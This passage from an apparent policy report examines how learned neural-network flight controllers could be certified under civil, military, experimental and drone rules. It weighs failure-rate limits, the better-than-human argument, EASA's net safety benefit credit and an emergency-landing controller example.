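Cooperation between regulators is also growing. In 2025 the FAA and the authorities of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to share means of compliance for air taxis. EASA is not part of that group, but in June 2026 it agreed with the FAA to align how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. The agencies' leaders will review progress regularly (Ryan 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agreement is a statement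 of intent, and the two agencies still differ on how much weight to give a network's development process.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify novel aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). The agency has already begun using AI to process waivers for small drones, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). AI could plausibly save time in checking thousands of documents against a list of rules. But it cannot settle what evidence should count for a learned inner loop, because regulators have not yet agreed on the standard for AI to apply.

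### The same technology under other rules

Learned controllers already fly jets and drones legally. The rules that allow this limit who could be hurt much more strictly than they limit how often the controller fails.

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 flight hours on average. The chance of one occurring during a 200-hour research programme is about 18 per cent, and a safety pilot is there to catch it. In a fleet of 100 regional jets, hundreds would occur each year.

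#### Military aircraft

The US Air Force is its own airworthiness authority. Its engineers compare an aircraft with a handbook of criteria and, where it falls short, estimate the remaining risk under the standard MIL-STD-882E. The standard assigns a risk level based on a hazard's severity and its probability over the aircraft's life. The higher the level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. For a hazard that could kill, a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 is rated a "serious" risk, which a programme executive officer may accept.

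For a fighter that flies 8,000 hours, the upper end of that range works out at

1 / 1,000 ÷ 8,000 = about 1 in 8 million per flight hour

which is 125 times looser than the civil limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Greater risks need a more senior signature, but the standard does not forbid them. No FAA official can accept risk in this way short of granting a formal exemption.

The crews also reduce the risk in the AI flights. They are trained to expect trouble and have ejection seats, and a pilot who switches off the AI in a VENOM F-16 is back in a standard fighter. This resembles run-time assurance, which uses a monitor and a backup, except that the monitor is a person.

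The armed forces also have a reason to accept more risk, since a pilot with a worse controller may lose a fight, whereas an airline passenger gains little from a controller that can turn the aircraft harder. DARPA wants human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which would have no crew on board to put at risk but could still endanger people on the ground.

#### Experimental aircraft

A company can fly a learned controller in a civil aircraft under an experimental certificate (EASA's equivalent is a permit to fly). For research, the applicant describes the aircraft, the purpose of the experiment, the expected number of flights or hours, and the area where the aircraft will fly. The applicant does not have to show that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

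The FAA imposes operating limits instead. The aircraft must stay in an assigned test area until its pilot has shown that it is controllable at normal speeds, and it must normally keep away from densely populated areas. These limits protect most people outside the aircraft. The pilot has to tell anyone aboard that the aircraft is experimental, so they accept the risk knowingly. It may not carry people or goods for payment.

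This route is good for collecting evidence, but the company can't sell tickets on these flights. Research flying also rarely produces enough hours to show by test that even major failures are rare enough.

#### Small drones

Since 2016, the FAA's Part 107 rules have let people fly drones under 55 pounds commercially without an airworthiness certificate. The remote pilot needs a licence, must normally keep the drone in sight, and must fly below 400 feet and 100 miles per hour. A company can put a learned inner loop in such a drone without showing the FAA how it was trained.

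For flights over people, the rules mainly concern how hard a drone would hit someone. The looser of two injury limits corresponds to being hit by a rigid object that transfers 25 foot-pounds of energy, or about 34 joules. The Delft racing drone weighs 966 grams and reached about 100 km/h, which gives it about 370 joules. If it transferred all that energy to a person, the impact would be about 11 times the limit, regardless of how well the drone flew.

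Longer flights have needed case-by-case permission. The FAA planned to replace much of this in 2026 with a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposed version, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, without type certification. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Drones that heavy could do far more damage, so the standards would need more detail on how the drone controls itself.

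| Route | What a learned controller must show | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Civil type certificate | That it meets limits as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Paying passengers, who cannot judge the risk, and people below |
| US military tests | That an official of the right rank accepts the remaining risk | Test crews, and a few people below |
| Experimental certificate | That the flights have a research purpose and stay within set limits | Volunteers aboard, and a few people below |
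| Part 107 drone | Nothing about the controller itself | People below, from a small aircraft |

### Other explanations

Weak demand probably explains much of the absence of learned flight controls. The A350, certified in 2014, is qualified to land itself in very poor visibility with conventional software. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) shows demand for autonomy, but not for learned flight control, because Joby does not use machine learning to stabilise the aircraft.

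Small drones are a test of this explanation, because nobody needs approval to put a neural network in one. ArduPilot and PX4, the two best-known open-source drone autopilots, still use conventional control loops by default. If certification were the only obstacle, learned controllers should already dominate in small drones. Conventional loops need little computing power, are easy to adjust and work well enough for photography or deliveries.

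Demand and regulation are hard to separate completely, however. A manufacturer that knows of no way to certify a learned controller at DAL A has little reason to pay for the research, and without research nobody finds out how much fuel the controller could save or how much it could improve safety. The lack of applications is therefore weak evidence that nobody wants learned controllers.

Immature technology is a stronger explanation for now. The armed forces can accept more risk and have an obvious use for better manoeuvring, yet they still put safety pilots aboard the F-16s. Delft's drones crashed because their position estimates failed, not because of regulation. But maturity and certification overlap, because much of what regulators ask for, such as evidence of behaviour outside the training data, is what an engineer would want before calling the technology mature.

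Liability could discourage manufacturers even after approval. A type certificate does not generally protect a manufacturer from lawsuits in American courts. After the MAX accidents, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines, and also faced claims from the victims' families. A company that had installed a learned controller would have to explain in court why it gave a fatal command. In the EU, a new directive on defective products applies from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. It allows a court to presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it easily could with a neural network. Liability has probably not delayed the certification of any learned controller so far, because none is known to have got far enough. It may still be one reason companies start with advisory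 functions, where a pilot makes the decision.

Duplicate approvals add little time when both regulators accept the same methods. The FAA certified the A350 in November 2014, six weeks after EASA, because the agencies had worked in parallel. After the MAX accidents, EASA insisted on its own review and let the aircraft return about ten weeks after the FAA did. Duplication could delay a learned controller much longer, since the two agencies might ask for different evidence. But neither agency has a method yet for approving one at DAL A, so there is no approval process to duplicate.

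### An estimate for the regional jet

The company could certify most of the jet while it waited for a method that covers the controller. The delay caused by learning is therefore the time by which the controller finishes after everything else:

delay from learning = m + e − T, or zero if that is negative

T is the time it would take to certify the jet with a conventional controller, m is the time until regulators agree on a method for DAL A, and e is the time the company then needs to produce evidence and get it accepted. Suppose the company applies in December 2026 and e is four years, which is a guess.

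| Time for the rest of the jet | Method agreed in mid-2029 | Method agreed in mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, like the A350 | 1.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 7 years, the top of EASA's usual range | None | 5.5 years |
| 13 years, like the 777-9 so far | None | None |

If the method for certifying learned control arrived in mid-2029, the latest date in the FAA's 2024 estimate, and the rest of the jet followed an ordinary timetable, learning would account for roughly half of the total wait. If certifying the rest of the jet went as badly as it did for the 777-9, learning might add no delay.

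However, no sensible manufacturer would make a new jet's schedule depend on an approval date that regulators have not promised. It would certify the aircraft with a conventional inner loop and perhaps add a network years later as a design change. Measured by the jet's timetable, learning would have caused no delay, even though passengers would still be flying without a learned controller.

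## Arguing for approval from better-than-human performance

An applicant with no accepted method at DAL A could instead argue that human pilots sometimes make fatal mistakes, so a controller that makes fewer should be good enough, whatever its absolute failure rate. Neither the FAA nor EASA accepts this argument as grounds for a type certificate, though EASA has started to give limited credit for the accidents a new system might prevent.

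### What regulators ask of pilots

In the United States, a private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying, a written exam and a practical test. An airline transport pilot normally needs 1,500 hours. By the formula for failure-free flying, 1,500 hours without an accident rule out only accident rates worse than about one per 500 hours. That bound is two million times looser than the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The exams pilots must also pass don't measure a failure rate.

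One reason to require more proof from software than from human pilots is that examiners have long experience with people. US general aviation, which is most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, logged 28.4 million hours in 2023, whereas a learned controller starts with no record. But every copy of a controller adds to the same record, so a hundred regional jets using one controller would log 250,000 hours a year, roughly what ten airline pilots fly in their whole careers.

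Regulators do put a number on one kind of pilot failure. Several authorities, including Britain's, have used a "1 per cent rule" for medical fitness, under which an airline pilot may have up to a 1 per cent chance a year of sudden incapacitation. That is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of a short flight is critical, and that the other pilot fails to take over in one critical case out of 100:

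1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The rule accepts a failure rate for one pilot a thousand times higher than the aircraft's limit because a second pilot can take over. Run-time assurance applies the same reasoning to a learned controller, with a monitor and a backup in place of the second pilot.

### The cost of waiting

US general aviation had 1,097 accidents in 2023, 186 of them fatal, or 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours (General Aviation News, 2025). That is the most recent year with full data, according to State Aviation Journal's *AOPA's Air Safety Institute Releases 35th Richard G. McSpadden Report*. About 70 per cent of the accidents in non-commercial fixed-wing aircraft were pilot-related. Airlines are far safer. Their trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights worldwide in 2024.

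If the 70 per cent share also held for fatal accidents across general aviation, pilots would account for about 130 of the 186. Suppose all these aircraft had a learned controller that prevented half of the 130 but caused some fatal accidents of its own.

| How often the controller causes a fatal accident | Caused per year | Prevented per year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million hours | 28 | 65 | 37 fewer |
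| Once in 500,000 hours | 57 | 65 | 8 fewer |
| Once in 200,000 hours | 142 | 65 | 77 more |

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition in the smallest class of aircraft is one in a million. The controller in the second row would exceed that limit by a factor of two, yet using it would reduce deaths.

This reasoning is best known from *The Enemy of Good*, a study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the study's several hundred scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early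 introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario.

The result depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. It also depends on the public tolerating the early crashes, and Kalra thought a backlash against one of them could stop the industry. Kalra's own view was that the right moment probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND also reported that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had become safer than a human driver. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND says had no influence on the study.)

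The argument is weaker for aircraft. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so a small improvement there saves many lives, whereas airlines have very few accidents left to prevent. Aircraft owners also replace equipment slowly. Suppose a controller prevents a tenth of fatal general aviation accidents in aircraft that have it, and its share of flying grows by two percentage points a year. Over 20 years it would prevent about 78 fatal accidents. A five-year delay would cut that to about 45, which is a real loss but small compared with RAND's. Fixed networks would also improve more slowly than the cars in RAND's study, because each retrained version has to go through safety assurance again.

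The human record is improving too. AOPA expects 2025 to be the safest year on record for US general aviation. General Aviation News' *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (2026) put the estimated fatal accident rate at 0.52 per 100,000 hours for the fiscal year up to 24 August. A controller 10 per cent safer than the pilots of 2023 would have a rate of 0.585, above that estimate. If an applicant took five years to prove an advantage over today's pilots, that advantage could disappear in the meantime.

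### What an average leaves out

Copies of a network all share the same weaknesses, whereas pilots' weaknesses vary. Suppose a certain combination of gust and flap setting occurs once in 100,000 flights, and one pilot in 50 mishandles it, causing one accident in 5 million flights. A network that always mishandles it would cause 50 times as many of these accidents, even if it flies better than every pilot the rest of the time.

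Shared flaws also make the total number of accidents harder to predict. Suppose a regulator gives a new network a 90 per cent chance of causing no accidents and a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 a year. Its expected total is ten a year. A large group of pilots might have the same expected total, but the regulator could rely on their actual total being close to ten, whereas the network's would be either zero or 100. The two 737 MAX crashes, less than five months apart, had the same cause. However, one repair to a network can remove a fault from every aircraft, while pilots have to learn a lesson one by one.

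A controller can also lower the average accident rate while causing new kinds of accident. If it prevents 30 stall crashes a year and flies 20 aircraft into hillsides that their pilots would have avoided, there are ten fewer crashes, but the 20 new ones kill people who would otherwise have been safe. The average pilot is a questionable standard, because accident totals include tired, inexperienced and reckless pilots. A controller that beats the average could still be worse than the careful professional it replaces.

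A learned controller should also be compared with pilots who use the automation already available. Airliner accident rates already reflect autopilots, terrain warnings and envelope protection, so a learned controller gets no credit for preventing an accident that a conventional system would have prevented anyway. Pilots also prevent disasters, most of which are never counted. In 2009 a crew lost both engines to a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Replacing the pilots behind 70 per cent of accidents would therefore not reduce accidents by 70 per cent, because the new system would also have to prevent the accidents that pilots prevent now.

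Another objection is that airline passengers do not choose whether software flies their aircraft, and people on the ground do not choose to take any risk at all. Passengers don't choose their pilot either, so this objection alone cannot justify a stricter standard for software. But it does count against treating lives saved and lives lost as interchangeable when they belong to different people. Eding Yi, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that air taxis will need clear rules about who benefits, who bears the risk and who is responsible when automated decisions cause harm.

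People in the industry are also wary. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports a survey in which about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI.

### Pilots and manufacturers

The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, where it considers "black box" systems unsuitable. It also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. Pilots have jobs at stake, but their point about opaque systems matches the difficulty regulators have with traceability.

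US manufacturers also argue, in the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. They want regulators to judge the complete system instead of the model inside it, to start with low-criticality or safety-enhancing uses, and to add new rules only where existing ones leave a gap.

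The pilots and the manufacturers mean different things by equal standards. The pilots want a network to be as open to inspection as other software, while the manufacturers want it to be as safe in operation, however it works inside. The manufacturers' position is closer to the argument for comparing networks with human pilots, since it concerns results, but they ask for parity with conventional equipment rather than with pilots. A conventional inner loop on a regional jet has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, so under parity a learned one would have to meet it too.

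### Equivalent safety and exemptions

Under 14 CFR 21.21, the FAA can already certify a design that does not meet a particular requirement if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. EASA has a similar procedure. The FAA applied 21.21 to the Cirrus SR20, a four-seat aircraft certified in 1998. The rules for light single-engined aircraft required manufacturers to demonstrate recovery from a spin. Cirrus instead offered a wing that made a spin less likely and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground, and the FAA accepted them as equivalent.

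This route does not suit the better-than-human argument, because the FAA compares the substitute with the safety that the rule would have provided, not with the record of human pilots. It also helps applicants who achieve safety by a different means, whereas a learned controller mainly lacks evidence that it is safe. Cirrus, for example, could test its parachute, but a company that offered a network's superior flying as a compensating factor would still have to prove that the network flies better.

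A petition for an exemption suits the argument that delay causes deaths better. The applicant has to explain why an exemption would be in the public interest, and either why it would not reduce safety or how it would provide safety at least equal to the rule's. The FAA could consider the accidents a controller would prevent, but it would need convincing figures, and the obstacle would again be the hundreds of thousands of test hours needed to show that the controller matches the human record.

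### EASA's credit for safety benefits

Airworthiness assessments have traditionally looked at what happens when equipment fails, and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) introduced such credit for light aircraft. EASA had found that better information or a lighter workload for the pilot might have made most small helicopter accidents and many light aeroplane accidents less likely, and that certification costs kept equipment that could provide them off the market. The policy is non-binding and covers all kinds of technology.

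A company that wants the credit goes through five steps:

1. It describes the change, justifies the safety benefit and submits the usual hazard assessment.
2. EASA checks eligibility. The aircraft must be a small single-engined aeroplane or a small helicopter, and the equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has already identified. It must not extend what the aircraft may do, for example by allowing flight in cloud.
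3. EASA assesses the benefit by judgement, a process it admits is "somewhat subjective".
4. An internal board weighs the benefit against the risk, and may lower the DAL by one level or refuse.
5. The company shows compliance at the agreed level.

The severity rating and the permitted failure rate stay the same, and the only change is that the company does less work to show that the development was sound. EASA will not accept DAL D for a catastrophic failure condition, and it may add restrictions where DAL D is used for a hazardous one. It also warns against counting the same credit twice, since a reduction to DAL D might also allow a simpler method of compliance.

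EASA now proposes to apply the idea to AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 3, the June 2026 draft of the concept paper, would allow a one-level reduction for AI shown to make operations safer overall. A dedicated board would again decide whether to grant it. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower the level below a set minimum.

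The value of one level depends on where the network starts.

| Reduction | DO-178C objectives | Effect for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 71 to 69 | Almost none, because EASA's initial limits exclude both levels |
| B to C | 69 to 62 | Large, because EASA and the planned joint standard accept networks at C |
| C to D | 62 to 26 | Large, because the objectives that a network fails do not apply at D |

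A learned inner loop in a regional jet would gain nothing from the credit, because its failure condition is catastrophic. The credit is more useful for a network whose failure is hazardous, such as one that shares control with a conventional system. Reducing that network's assurance level from B to C could make approval possible if EASA extends the credit to larger aircraft, which the 2021 policy does not cover.

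In September 2026 EASA stated that some AI brings a demonstrable safety benefit, and also that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These statements are consistent, but they leave the board a difficult judgement. A lower DAL means less evidence about the network, so the board has to be confident that the network will prevent more accidents than any extra faults will cause.

The draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. If the company recorded a network's commands without carrying them out, it could compare them with the pilot's on the same flight. But because the pilot would be flying, the recording would not show how the network's own errors build up.

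### An emergency controller for a light aircraft

Suppose the pilot of a four-seat, single-engine aircraft collapses, and none of the three passengers can fly. A learned controller takes over, chooses a runway and lands. Garmin Autoland already does this on some aircraft using rules written by engineers, but in this example no such system is available for the aircraft.

The case for counting human performance is very strong here, because with no pilot able to fly, the alternative is a passenger following instructions over the radio. This sometimes works. In Florida in 2022, a passenger with no flying experience landed a Cessna safely. But a controller that lands safely nine times out of ten would almost certainly do better. By the same statistics as before, 29 successful test landings in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the controller succeeds at least 90 per cent of the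 time, provided the tests represent real emergencies. A company could fly those tests in a few weeks with a safety pilot aboard.

Waiting would also lead to deaths. Suppose pilots collapse in this way once in 5 million flight hours. US general aviation flies 28.4 million hours a year, so there would be about six such emergencies a year, and a controller in every aircraft would handle about five of them safely.

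The objections concern the other flights, on which the pilot is healthy. Suppose the controller takes over by mistake once in 100,000 hours and also fails one landing in ten.

| Across US general aviation, per year | Pilot cannot cancel | Pilot cancels 99 false takeovers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that end safely | 5 | 5 |
| False takeovers | 284 | 284 |
| Crashes after false takeovers | 28 | 0.3 |

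Without a way to cancel a takeover, the controller would kill far more people than it saved, even though it flies better than any of the passengers. The whole fleet would also share any fault in the takeover logic. If the logic misclassified a broken radio as an unresponsive pilot, the controller could take over many aircraft. Engineers can guard against this with ordinary switches and checks, as they can on Autoland, and add a switch that disconnects the network.

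With those in place, the design would crash after a real emergency once in 50 million hours, when the pilot collapses and the landing also fails. It would crash after a false takeover once in 100 million hours. Both rates are well within the ordinary limit for the smallest class of aircraft, one per million hours. The first figure depends on the regulator accepting a rate for pilot incapacitation, as the 1 per cent rule does, even though the FAA accepts no probabilities for crew errors.

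The network would still need DAL C, because a wrong command close to the ground would be catastrophic. The controller would save lives nearly every time it was needed, but the net safety benefit policy would not lower the requirement to DAL D, because EASA does not allow that for a catastrophic condition. DAL C is still within EASA's initial limits if the company trains the network by supervised learning, perhaps on recorded landings by good pilots.

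The lack of a human overseer is harder to deal with. Taken literally, the European Cockpit Association's rule that people must make every decision would leave the passengers with no one to fly the aircraft. The manufacturers' principle favours approval, because it would hold the network to the same safety requirements as Autoland. But EASA's first proposed AI rules leave out Level 3, the category this controller would belong to. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and none before 2050 for those that nobody can override.

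Proposed Issue 3 describes two substitutes for a pilot's supervision. A remote person could step in when the system raises an alert, or a separate automatic monitor could supervise the system. A remote pilot would need a reliable data link to an aircraft that might be low, in cloud and far from any airport. An automatic monitor would need no link, but it would have to recognise a bad approach and have a safer alternative, which in a light aircraft could be a parachute.
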